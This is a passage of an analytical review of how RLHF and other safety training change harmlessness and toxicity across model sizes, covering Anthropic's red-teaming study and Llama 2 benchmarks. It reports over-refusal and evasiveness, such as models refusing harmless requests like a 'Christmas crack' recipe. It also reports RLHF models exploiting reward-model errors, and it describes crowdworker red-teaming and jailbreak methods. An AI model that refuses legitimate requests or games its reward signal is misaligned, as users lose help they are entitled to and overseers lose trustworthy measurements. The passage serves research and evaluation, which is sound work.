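Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used human judges instead of a toxicity classifier. A crowdworker chatted with two models at once, saw one reply from each at every turn and chose between them. The researchers discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure, and converted the rest into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If models A and B have scores E_A and E_B, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A's reply is

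P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Two models with equal Elo scores each have an even chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 100 points raises the chance to 64%, and a lead of 200 raises it to 76%. Reward models use the same curve on a different scale, where a gap of 1 in reward score equals about 174 Elo points. A program finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

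Only differences between Elo scores have meaning. Adding 100 points to every model's score changes none of the predicted win rates, so no score marks a harmless model, and a relative reduction in harm can't be calculated. For example, a study can report that RLHF gains 150 points at each of two model sizes, but not that it removes 80% of the harm at either.

Elo gains are also imprecise unless the workers make many comparisons. With 400 independent comparisons between two evenly matched models, the difference in their scores has a 95% margin of error of about ±34 points. If a study measures the gain from training this way at two model sizes, the margin for the difference between the two gains is about ±48 points. Both margins are wider if one model wins most of the comparisons.

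### Harmlessness by model size

Bai and colleagues collected separate preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the harmlessness task, workers tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with something harmful, such as a bank robbery. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, and training then favoured the other. A harmlessness score therefore also reflects politely worded help with a crime, which a toxicity classifier tends to miss.

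Bai and colleagues mainly compared context-distilled models with RLHF models of the same sizes. They found that RLHF improved harmlessness and helpfulness far more than increasing model size did, and that it improved even models more than fifty times smaller than the 52B one. They describe the lines for the two kinds of model, plotted against size, as "roughly parallel".

Parallel lines mean that the Elo gain from RLHF is about the same at every size. If the gain were 200 points, for example, workers would prefer the RLHF model's reply 76% of the time at both the smallest and largest sizes. This is fairly weak evidence against a widening gain, because the description covers a figure that plots both helpfulness and harmlessness, and "roughly" is consistent with a modest trend in either.

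The training data probably put the smaller models at a disadvantage. Nearly all the comparisons involved replies from 52B models, so the reward model was trained on little text of the kind that small models write. Training was also less stable at small sizes. Both problems would tend to make the gain grow with size. With data from models of every size, the small models might have gained more, and the lines might even have converged.

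The starting point matters too. Bai and colleagues began RLHF from context-distilled models, so the gap between the lines leaves out whatever distillation had already achieved:

total gain over the base model = gain from distillation + gain from RLHF

Suppose distillation adds 20 Elo points to a small model and 80 to a large one, and RLHF adds another 150 to each. The total gain over the base model then grows from 170 to 230 points. This is plausible because distillation reduced toxicity more in larger models in the 2021 results. A constant gain over a distilled model therefore does not establish a constant gain over a base model, and the two papers' results can both be correct.

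### Helpful-only training

Bai and colleagues trained some RLHF models on helpfulness data alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The models trained on both were much less harmful and still very helpful, while the helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. The training method was the same, so the difference came from the preference data.

The reward models show why. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful of two replies, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. When a user asks for help with a crime, the more helpful reply is often the more harmful one, so training a model to please the user teaches it to favor harmful replies to such requests.

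*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) tracked harmfulness during the training of new 52B models. The paper is mainly about a method in which a language model judges harmlessness according to written principles, but it also includes helpful-only and helpful-and-harmless RLHF baselines, both trained from a pretrained base model. On an automatic harmfulness score, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the other became less harmful. Comparisons of RLHF across model sizes are therefore hard to interpret unless the preference data stay the same, because a change in the mix of data could reverse the effect.

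More harmlessness data is not always better. At an earlier stage of their project, Bai, Jones and colleagues found that many RLHF models gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn, and few replies are more harmless. The models had also learned from the workers' choices what to avoid, but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

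### When classifiers and human judges disagree

In *Constitutional AI*, the helpful-and-harmless model's automatic harm score kept improving during training, but its harmlessness Elo score from human comparisons declined in the later stages. The automatic score came from a language model trained to predict workers' ratings, from 0 to 4, of how well they had provoked harm. It covered 64 hand-picked prompts, with 256 replies to each.

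The researchers suspect that the model had become more evasive. They had told the judges to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two similarly harmless replies, so an evasive reply would lose even though it did no harm. The new instructions probably also explain why the gap in harmlessness between helpful-only and helpful-and-harmless models was much smaller than in the earlier study, although the judges and base models had changed too.

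This disagreement appeared over the course of training at one model size, but it could also appear across sizes. In the invented example below, a judge who sees one toxic and one harmless reply always picks the harmless one. When both replies are harmless or both are toxic, the judge chooses on other grounds, and the larger tuned model wins fewer of these pairs because it is more evasive.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
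|---|---|---|
| Base model's toxicity rate | 20% | 40% |
| Tuned model's toxicity rate | 5% | 5% |
| Absolute reduction | 15 points | 35 points |
| Pairs where only the base reply is toxic | 19% | 38% |
| Pairs where only the tuned reply is toxic | 4% | 3% |
| Remaining pairs | 77% | 59% |
| Tuned reply preferred in remaining pairs | 70% | 59% |
| Tuned reply preferred overall | 73% | 73% |
| Elo gain | about 170 | about 170 |

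As model size increases, the reduction measured by the classifier more than doubles, while the gain in human comparisons stays constant. Both results are valid because the classifier measures how often toxic text appears, while the judges also respond to how well the model handles the request.

Different judges can also disagree about the same model. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared a preference-trained model called Beaver-v3 with Alpaca-7B, an earlier instruction-tuned model. Beaver-v3's Elo gain was 238 points on harmlessness and 364 on helpfulness according to human judges, and 268 and 245 according to GPT-4. Changing the judge partway through a series of model sizes could therefore create an apparent trend, as changing the version of a classifier can.

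Human judges may also fail to notice differences between large models. When Askell and colleagues had workers compare HHH-prompted models for helpfulness and honesty, the 13B model beat the 3B model 66% of the time (a lead of about 115 Elo points), but the 52B model beat the 13B model only 55% of the time (about 35 points). Both steps are roughly fourfold increases in size. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the small gap on the workers' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. If judgements of harmlessness have the same weakness, gains that seem to level off at large sizes may do so partly because the judges miss differences.

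## Red teaming of four model types at three sizes

Red teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model produce harmful output. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a determined user can adapt to the model's answers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models, which were of four types at 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. On one of the paper's two outcome measures, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed a flat trend. This is the paper's headline finding, but on the other measure no type shows a clear trend with size.

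### The attackers' task

The workers, all based in the United States, held open-ended conversations with an assistant and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Ganguli and colleagues told them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack, but let them decide what counted as harmful. Before starting, each worker wrote a short description of their plan. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were talking to.

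At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies and the conversation continued from there, as in the harmlessness task that Bai and colleagues describe. Seeing two replies gives the attacker more chances to get a harmful one. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a four-turn conversation would have a 34% chance of producing at least one harmful reply, compared with 19% if the worker saw one reply per turn. The results therefore reflect something close to worst-case behaviour, as expected maximum toxicity does.

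### The four types of model

The plain model was a base model prompted with one example conversation so that it would reply as an assistant. The second type was prompted with the 14 conversations of the HHH prompt instead, or had been trained to imitate their effect through context distillation. For rejection sampling, the HHH-prompted model wrote 16 replies, a reward model scored them, and the worker saw the two scored least harmful. The RLHF model also started from the HHH-prompted model.

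Unlike in InstructGPT, the reward model was always the same size as the model it scored, so the 2.7B RLHF model was trained with a 2.7B reward model and the 52B model with a 52B one.

The number of attacks varied widely:

| Size | Plain | HHH-prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13B | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52B | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

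Nearly half of the attacks targeted the 52B HHH-prompted model, because the workers' choices between its replies provided the harmlessness data for training the reward models. Rejection sampling and RLHF both need a reward model, so workers could attack those types only after much of this data had been collected. Random assignment therefore balances the workers only across the models available at the time. Bai and colleagues, who describe the training of these models, note that their pool of workers changed during the project and that its quality probably improved. Comparisons between types may therefore be less fair than comparisons between sizes of one type.

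### Self-rated success and the harmlessness score

The first outcome measure is the worker's own rating of the attack, from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Most ratings were near 0 or 4, and workers reported success about 35% of the time.

The second is the minimum harmlessness score. A reward model scores every reply the assistant gave, taking the conversation up to that point into account, and the lowest score stands for the whole conversation:

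minimum harmlessness score = minₜ r(xₜ, yₜ)

Here yₜ is the assistant's reply at turn *t* and xₜ is everything before it. A higher score means less harm. If four replies score 1.2, 0.4, −2.1 and 0.9, the conversation gets the lowest score, −2.1. Using the average score instead did not significantly change the results. As with Elo scores, only differences between these scores have meaning.

On average, attacks that workers rated as more successful had lower harmlessness scores, but the scores varied widely at every rating. The rating reflects whether the attacker felt the attack had worked, while the score is based on a reward model's estimate of how harmful the worst reply was. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. By that standard,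 anyone claiming that attacks on RLHF models "succeeded less" at larger sizes has to specify which of the two measures they are using.

### What changed with size

| Model type | Self-rated success | Minimum harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No clear trend | Flat |
| HHH-prompted | No clear trend | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | No clear trend; hard to attack | Flat; least harmful type |
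| RLHF | No clear trend | Improves with size; level with rejection sampling at 52B |

The harmlessness score is flat across sizes for the plain models but improves for the RLHF models, so the gain from RLHF grows with size on that measure. On self-rated success, neither type has a clear trend, so there is no good evidence that the gain changes. Whether the benefit of RLHF appears to grow with size therefore depends on the measure, even though both measures come from the same conversations.

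Later papers tend to omit this detail. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test set for attacks on language models, cites the 2022 study as suggesting that larger models would be harder to red team, but does not limit this to RLHF models or to the score. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, correctly reports the trend for RLHF models and a flat result for the other types, but does not name the measure either.

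Noise in self-ratings could hide a modest trend. Suppose the true success rate is 35% and workers make about 2,500 independent attacks at each of two sizes. The difference between the two rates then has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.6 points. But attacks by the same worker tend to be similar. If a different group of 50 workers attacked each size, and attacks by one worker had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about ±6 points. A fall of 4 points could then easily go unnoticed, though a fall of 20 points would still be obvious.

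### RLHF and the score that judged it

Reward models supplied both the training target for RLHF and the harmlessness score. Ganguli and colleagues say in a footnote that they expected RLHF models to do well for this reason. Some of the improvement could come from replies that exploit the reward model's errors without being less harmful.

Bai and colleagues tested how quickly this happens. They split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one for RLHF and the other only to check the results. Their scores agreed early in training, but later the model used for RLHF gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In a separate test of helpfulness at 52B, the reward model predicted a much larger gain than workers' choices showed, partly because live conversations differed from the prompts used for the prediction.

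Exploiting the reward model's errors would raise an RLHF model's harmlessness score at any size, so it does not by itself explain a trend with size. Training each RLHF model against a reward model of its own size might explain one. In describing the scoring, Ganguli and colleagues do not give the size of the reward model that scored the conversations. If it was the 52B one, the 52B RLHF model was trained against the same reward model that scored it, or a closely related one, while the 2.7B model was trained against a much smaller one with different errors. Bai and colleagues found that small models trained against reward models of their own size eventually scored poorly on the 52B reward model.

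The workers' ratings do not have this problem, because no model trained directly on them, and they show no clear trend. The trend may be partly a product of the scoring, or the ratings may be too noisy to show it.

### Rejection sampling at 2.7B

Rejection sampling was already the hardest type to attack at 2.7B, and RLHF only caught up with it at 52B. The gain from RLHF can be written as

RLHF's gain over plain = rejection sampling's gain over plain − RLHF's shortfall from rejection sampling

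The plain and rejection-sampling scores are both flat, so the first term on the right barely changes with size. Nearly all the growth in RLHF's gain must come from the shrinking shortfall. These invented scores show the pattern:

| | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RLHF | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| RLHF's gain over plain | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
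| RLHF's shortfall from rejection sampling | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

A plausible explanation is that small RLHF models' responses were less harmless than those their own reward models could already pick out. This is inferred from the pattern of results, and Ganguli and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, the trend reflects how well RLHF worked on small models more than any special safety in large ones.

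Rejection sampling is easier than RLHF because it needs only two harmless replies among 16 and a reward model that can find them. Even if 80% of the replies to a hostile message were harmful, at least two of the 16 would be harmless 86% of the time. RLHF has to change the model's parameters so that almost any reply it writes is acceptable. That was probably harder for the small models, whose training was less stable and relied on comparisons of replies from the 52B model.

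RLHF can also move much further from the starting model, which gives it more opportunity to exploit a weak reward model. By an approximation that Bai and colleagues use, keeping the best 2 of 16 replies corresponds to a KL divergence of about log(16/2), or 2.1. The KL divergence in their RLHF runs typically stayed below 100, which still allows a far larger change.

Another of their results supports this reading. When models of every size trained against the same reward model, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence:

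reward gain ≈ s · √KL

The slope *s* was similar across sizes, so moving a small model a given distance from its starting point gained about as much reward as moving a large one. Training all three sizes against the 52B reward model and having people judge the replies would help show how much of the 2022 trend came from matching the reward model's size to that of the model being trained.

This reading is uncertain. Rejection sampling may look flat because its scores are already close to the best possible. Or a larger model may write more harmful replies while its larger reward model filters out more of them, so the two effects cancel out. Best-of-16 sampling is also not a fixed limit on RLHF. Bai and colleagues judged, very roughly, that their later RLHF models were at least as helpful as the best of 64 samples, so the harmlessness of RLHF models could keep improving beyond 52B.

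### The HHH prompt against live attackers

The HHH prompt had reduced toxicity on fixed prompts, most of all in the largest models. But it made no discernible difference to live attackers' ratings of their own success, and little difference to the harmlessness score. At 52B, the plain model scored as slightly less harmful than the HHH-prompted one.

Ganguli and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts may be less adversarial than a worker who can respond to each answer. The two experiments also differed in what the models were given. In the fixed-prompt experiment, only the HHH-prompted models received a request for non-toxic text. In the red-teaming experiment, they received no such request, and the attackers asked for harmful text. The plain models in that experiment also had an example conversation, which made them a stronger baseline.

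The odd result at 52B could instead come from the reward model's training data. The reward model learned from choices that workers made while attacking the 52B HHH-prompted model. Each time, the reply labelled as more harmful stayed in the conversation, so the reward model had learned to give lower scores to some of the replies it later judged. This could make the prompted model look worse than the plain one. The effect may be small, since Bai and colleagues usually trained reward models for a single pass over the data.

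The result for the HHH prompt is also a reason for caution when measuring preference training. A reduction in toxicity on fixed prompts may not hold when people deliberately try to elicit toxic output, and this could be more of a problem at some model sizes than at others.

### Evasive answers and kinds of harm

Ganguli and colleagues judged that rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive. In one of their examples, the model answers a harmful question at first, then becomes reluctant as the requests get worse. In another, an RLHF model stays helpful for longer, though it invents information, and finally refuses.

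Neither outcome measure penalises evasion. An attacker who gets only vague answers will probably report failure, and a reward model can easily rate such answers as harmless. The reward models were also trained on helpfulness data, which should discourage empty replies but evidently did not prevent them. RLHF catches up with rejection sampling at 52B, perhaps because the larger model handles attacks better or perhaps because it has become equally evasive. Counting refusals at each size would help distinguish these explanations.

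The rejection sampling and RLHF models had better average scores, but their score distributions still had long tails of harmful conversations. Anthropic staff also found successful types of attack on the RLHF model that do not appear in the published data.

Reviewers labelled the content of 1,000 attacks on the 52B HHH-prompted and RLHF models. The most common categories included hate speech and offensive language, discrimination, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating. Of these, attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often. Because much of the harm was not toxic language, a better harmlessness score does not necessarily mean a lower toxicity rate.

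Anthropic published the conversations and labeled each with the model's type and size, the worker's rating, the harmlessness score and an anonymous worker number. Researchers could run a toxicity classifier on the models' replies to see whether the RLHF trend also appears in toxicity scores. The attacks differ from model to model, so this comparison would be less controlled than one with fixed prompts.

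### Rater agreement and the authors' checks

To see whether people agreed on what counted as success, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of those 1,000 attacks. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With the original attacker and the three reviewers all using the five-point scale, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 or 4 counted as success and the rest as failure, and to 0.55 when the attacker's rating was left out. Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement.

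If raters called 35% of attacks successful, two raters would agree 54.5% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would correspond to agreement on about 77% of attacks. The lowest figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the standard form of Fleiss's kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 0 and a 4. The reviewers saw only 52B models, so it is unclear whether people agree equally well about smaller ones, whose replies may be harder to interpret.

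About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each. Some were much better at provoking harm than others, and some saved time by reusing a template with a few words changed. A few prolific workers could therefore create a false trend if they attacked some model sizes more than others.

Ganguli and colleagues checked for this with a mixed-effects regression, which in outline is

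outcome = worker's own average + harmfulness of the plan + recruitment platform + size + type + size × type

Including each worker's average adjusts for differences in skill and in the tendency to give high or low ratings. A reward model scored how harmful the plan was, based on the worker's written description. The size × type terms show whether size affects RLHF models differently from the others. The main results held for both outcome measures.

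They also held when Ganguli and colleagues added one outcome as a predictor of the other. This suggests that larger RLHF models scored as less harmful even when workers rated the attacks as equally successful, which is further evidence that the two measures capture different things.

These checks make it unlikely that a few unusual workers produced the RLHF trend. They do not account for the overlap between the reward used in training and the score used in testing, or for changes in a worker's skill over time. They also cannot show how much the result would vary if Anthropic repeated the training, which matters because there are only three model sizes.

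### Later evidence on size and attack success

Most later studies attack finished chat models without testing the base models they came from. They show whether chat models become harder to attack with size, but not whether preference training reduces toxicity more in larger models.

Their results conflict. *HarmBench* covers six model families between 7B and 70B and found substantial differences in robustness between families but no correlation with size within them. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) found that attack success fell steeply with size in both the Llama and Qwen2.5 families. In Qwen2.5, it fell from 71% at 0.5B to 13% at 72B. Pal's wider range of sizes cannot fully explain the conflict, because much of the fall in Qwen2.5 came between 7B and 72B. But Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and the large ones through hosted services, so the comparison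 does not isolate size. The automatic judge also agreed less with a human checker on the models where attacks succeeded most often.

Increasing model size without safety training seems to offer little reliable protection. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models without this training were sometimes, but not always, more robust, which fits the flat trend for the plain models in 2022.

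The attacker's ability also matters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target language models and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A study that uses the same attackers at every size could therefore find larger models harder to attack even if their safety training were no better. Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their capability, and the researchers attribute this to heavy safety tuning.

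Results with human attackers show a weaker link between capability and robustness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that capability explains only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also found little or no consistent correlation in a large public competition, but the institute's figure seems to come from the same competition, so the two results are probably not independent.

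## Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat from 7B to 70B

Meta published toxicity rates for the Llama 2 base models and the preference-trained Llama 2-Chat models at 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B. All four base models trained on 2 trillion tokens from the same data mix, which helps in comparing the reduction across sizes. However, the chat models wrote almost no toxic text on Meta's test at any size, so it shows little difference between them. Other tests do show differences between the chat models, but most leave out the base models. Meta did not release the 34B models, so outside researchers could not test them.

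### ToxiGen: almost zero at every size

*Llama 2* reports the share of outputs on ToxiGen prompts that a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen labeled toxic. The reductions below are calculated from those rates.

| Size | Base | Chat | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.25% | 0.00% | 21.25 points | 100% | undefined |
| 13B | 26.10% | 0.00% | 26.10 points | 100% | undefined |
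| 34B | 21.19% | 0.02% | 21.17 points | 99.91% | about 1,300 |
| 70B | 24.60% | 0.01% | 24.59 points | 99.96% | about 3,300 |

The absolute reduction rises, falls and rises again as model size increases, as does the base models' toxicity. The relative reduction is nearly 100% at every size. The odds ratio more than doubles between 34B and 70B, but this increase depends on a handful of outputs.

Meta also broke the results down by ToxiGen's 13 minority groups. Only three of the 52 Chat figures are above zero: 0.11% for prompts about Asian people and 0.17% for prompts about physical disability at 34B, and 0.16% for prompts about women at 70B. The published percentages fit groups of 883, 591 and 641 prompts, so each of these figures probably represents a single toxic output. By the same reasoning, the whole test had about 7,600 prompts. The 70B model's odds ratio would roughly halve with one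 more toxic output and be undefined with one fewer.

A model that produces no toxic outputs in 7,600 could still have a true toxicity rate of up to about 0.04%, by the rule of three. The true rates of the 7B and 13B Chat models could therefore differ severalfold, in either direction, without the test detecting it. The low sampling temperature of 0.1 also makes the test less likely to catch occasional toxic text.

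Toxicity rates differ between the base models by more than sampling error can explain. With 7,600 prompts, the difference between two models' rates has a margin of about ±1.4 percentage points, and the 7B and 13B models differ by nearly 5. Meta suggests that more pretraining data, or a different mix of it, made the 13B and 70B models more toxic than their Llama 1 counterparts. That cannot explain why the 7B and 34B models, trained on the same data, did not also become more toxic.

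ToxiGen can measure a partial reduction in toxicity when the tuned model still produces some toxic text. For example, instruction tuning lowered the toxicity rate of Falcon 7B from 14.53% to 7.89% and that of MPT 7B from 22.32% to 16.33%. All four sizes of Llama 2-Chat very rarely continue the ToxiGen prompts with text that the test's classifier flags, so the test cannot show whether preference training works better at one size than at another.

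### How Meta trained the Chat models

Safety training began with supervised examples. Annotators wrote prompts they thought might provoke an unsafe reply, then wrote the safe reply the model should give. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched entirely to RLHF for safety, partly because the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than the annotators'.

For RLHF, Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model might struggle to learn both. The reward for a reply combined them as follows:

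reward score = safety score, if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15

reward score = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta then rescaled this score and subtracted the usual KL penalty. One explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Under this rule, it would earn a high reward if the prompt had no tag and a low one if it did. A very unsafe reply would earn a low reward with or without the tag, however helpful it was, whereas InstructGPT's training prioritized helpfulness over safety.

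Meta used the third technique, context distillation, only for risky prompts. It added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to the prompt, then fine-tuned the model to give the resulting reply without the instruction. This helped most when the original reply was poor, but it could make a good reply vague or turn it into a needless refusal. Meta therefore kept the new reply only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

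Two details of the training make comparisons across sizes harder. Meta ran rejection sampling only with the 70B Chat model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected replies. The 7B and 13B models therefore learned partly by imitating a much larger one, as Anthropic's small context-distilled models did, and this probably narrowed the differences between sizes. The KL penalty may have widened them, because its coefficient β was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models but 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models, which let the larger models move further from their starting points. Meta did not measure how either choice affected toxicity, so even a clear trend across the Chat models would not isolate the effect of size.

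### Average toxicity on longer prompts

The longer, more hostile prompts in PolygloToxicityPrompts draw some measurable toxicity from the Chat models. Jain and colleagues tested Llama 2 in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, at a temperature of 0.7. The 7B figures here include Italian, so they differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Size | Base | Chat | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
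|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.268 | 0.095 | 0.173 | 65% |
| 13B | 0.296 | 0.078 | 0.218 | 74% |
| 70B | not tested | 0.088 | – | – |

From 7B to 13B, the reduction grows on both measures. The absolute reduction increases by 0.045 because the base model's toxicity rises by 0.028 and the Chat model's falls by 0.017.

At 70B, the Chat model's toxicity rises again, but the reduction is unknown without a score for the base model. The 70B base model would need to average about 0.306 for the absolute reduction to match the one at 13B, or about 0.33 for the relative reduction to match. Neither is implausible, since the 13B base model averages 0.296.

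The differences between the Chat models are small. With Italian excluded, the 7B and 13B models differ by a Cohen's d of about 0.26, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Jain and colleagues report a d below 0.15 for every comparison with the 70B model, and conclude that the effect of size on safety-trained models is unresolved. They found that toxicity in Tulu 2, an open family trained with DPO, instead rose and then fell with size.

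Even these differences may have little to do with abusive text. In the four languages other than Italian, the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell from 48.1% to 0.7% at 7B (a relative reduction of 98.5%) and from 50.7% to 0.5% at 13B (99.0%). It was 0.7% for the 70B Chat model, so the rates for all three Chat models are again close to zero. Much of the Chat models' average score of 0.08 to 0.10 is therefore probably the small positive score that Perspective gives to harmless text, and a slightly different style of reply could change it.

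A practitioner can treat the increase in toxicity reduction from 7B to 13B as a real difference between these two pairs of models, but should not assume it continues to 70B, where the only available figure suggests the opposite.

### Prompts from real users

Luong, Le and colleagues built a harder test, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024). They started with a million conversations between real users and 25 chatbots, and kept 6,571 prompts whose replies HateBERT rated as hateful. They then ran these prompts through five open models and selected the 2,546 whose replies had the highest Perspective scores. Many of the selected prompts contain jailbreaks, instructions designed to bypass a model's safety training.

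The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Perspective attribute | 7B-Chat | 13B-Chat | 70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 23.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Severe toxicity | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Identity attack | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Insult | 12.6 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Profanity | 15.8 | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| Threat | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Every score falls with size, so the 13B and 70B Chat models score lower than the 7B on all six attributes. This contradicts Luong and colleagues' statement that the 7B Chat model "consistently outperforms other models" on all six. The statement is correct for the seven models named in their description of the experiment, which include only the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat. They probably added the larger models later without revising it.

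The choice of prompts may exaggerate the trend. The 7B Chat model was one of five models used to select them, so some prompts are in the test because that model answered them badly. The 13B and 70B models were not used in the selection, and their toxicity scores differ by only 0.4 points, which is within sampling error if individual scores have a standard deviation of about 20. However, Microsoft's Orca 2 7B was also used to select the prompts, and it scored slightly lower on toxicity than the 13B version, so the bias does not always make the smaller model score higher.

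The test includes no Llama 2 base models, so it cannot show that preference training reduced toxicity at any size. Its results are more useful for choosing a model to deploy among hostile users. The 13B Chat model looks safer than the 7B one, but the 70B model is little better than the 13B on most attributes.

*SG-Bench* (2024), a broader safety test, also compares the two smaller Chat models. Its average failure rate, which includes tasks where the model must recognise harmful content, is 23.73% at 7B and 18.21% at 13B. On tasks where the model writes a reply, the rates are almost equal, at 10.48% and 10.00%. The larger model may recognise harmful text better without writing much less of it.

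### Human ratings and red teaming

Meta also collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts and had three people rate each reply from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). A reply counted as a violation if most raters gave it a 1 or a 2. The raters' agreement score for Llama 2-Chat was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*Llama 2* reports a low violation rate at every model size. It charts the rates but does not describe a trend. A small trend would be hard to detect. If the true rate were 4%, for example, the difference between two sizes would have a margin of error of about ±1.2 points.

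These rates also measure more than toxicity, because the prompts covered crime and unqualified advice as well as hateful content. Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations on advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer. Short replies can also lower the rate. Falcon's violation rate looked similar to that of the 34B Chat model, but its replies were often only a sentence or two long, and its average rating was 3.88 against 4.45. The ratings support using any of the four Chat models over a less carefully tuned one, but not one size over another. Without ratings of the base models, they also cannot show how much training helped.

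Meta's red teaming measured how many violation-triggering prompts each expert could write per hour, which stays further above its minimum of zero than the ToxiGen score does. For the 7B model, this rate fell 75%, from 1.8 to 0.45, over several rounds of testing and retraining. The 1.8 comes from an early version of the chat model, not the base model, and the paper reports the rate only for 7B. Measuring it for the base and Chat models at every size would test for a size effect better than ToxiGen does.

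### Refusals and false refusals

A Chat model could also score near zero on toxicity by refusing to engage. As Meta added more safety data to training, false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) became more common. They rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary requests, or from one case to eight, and from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, because it misread the name as a drug. The paper does not break these figures down by model size.

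*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested the Chat models without a system prompt on 80,000 harmless requests that might still trigger a refusal, which a language model had produced by rewriting harmful ones. The 7B model refused 16.5%, the 13B model 14.9% and the 70B model 13.9%. The larger models therefore do not appear to owe their low toxicity to more indiscriminate refusal. However, the study detected refusals by keyword, so a difference of two or three points could partly reflect how the models worded their responses.

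On a subset of about 1,000 harder prompts, where GPT-4 judged the replies, the order reversed and the 70B model refused more than the two smaller ones. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because they built the subset from prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused. Selecting prompts this way tends to make large models look worse, just as the choice of prompts in the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity test may have made the 7B model look worse.

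A developer choosing between sizes should test how often each model needlessly refuses requests from the intended application. Across the 80,000 prompts, refusal rates depended far more on the model's generation than on its size, with Llama 3 70B refusing only 2.2%.

### Meta's later releases

Meta published comparable figures for one later family, Code Llama, which it made by training Llama 2 further, mostly on computer code. *Code Llama* (2023) gives these ToxiGen rates:

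| Size | Base | Instruct | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 22.64% | 0.04% | 22.60 points |
| 13B | 22.45% | 0.01% | 22.44 points |
| 34B | 17.62% | 0.00% | 17.62 points |

Here the absolute reduction shrinks with size, although the larger tuned models are also slightly less toxic. This is again because of the base models, since the 34B one has less toxicity to remove. Someone who looked only at the absolute reduction could conclude that safety training works worse on larger models.

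Meta made the Instruct models safer by fine-tuning them on replies from Llama 2, including safe replies to adversarial prompts. Imitating a preference-trained model was evidently enough to bring their toxicity scores almost to zero, so a near-zero score on this test doesn't show that preference training at that size caused it.

For Llama 3, Meta relied mainly on its own tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) mentions ToxiGen but argues that outside benchmarks often lack breadth and depth. Meta used more than 4,000 prompts per capability or language to measure how often a model gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless borderline requests. Neither rate can be compared with the toxicity rates for Llama 2 and Code Llama.

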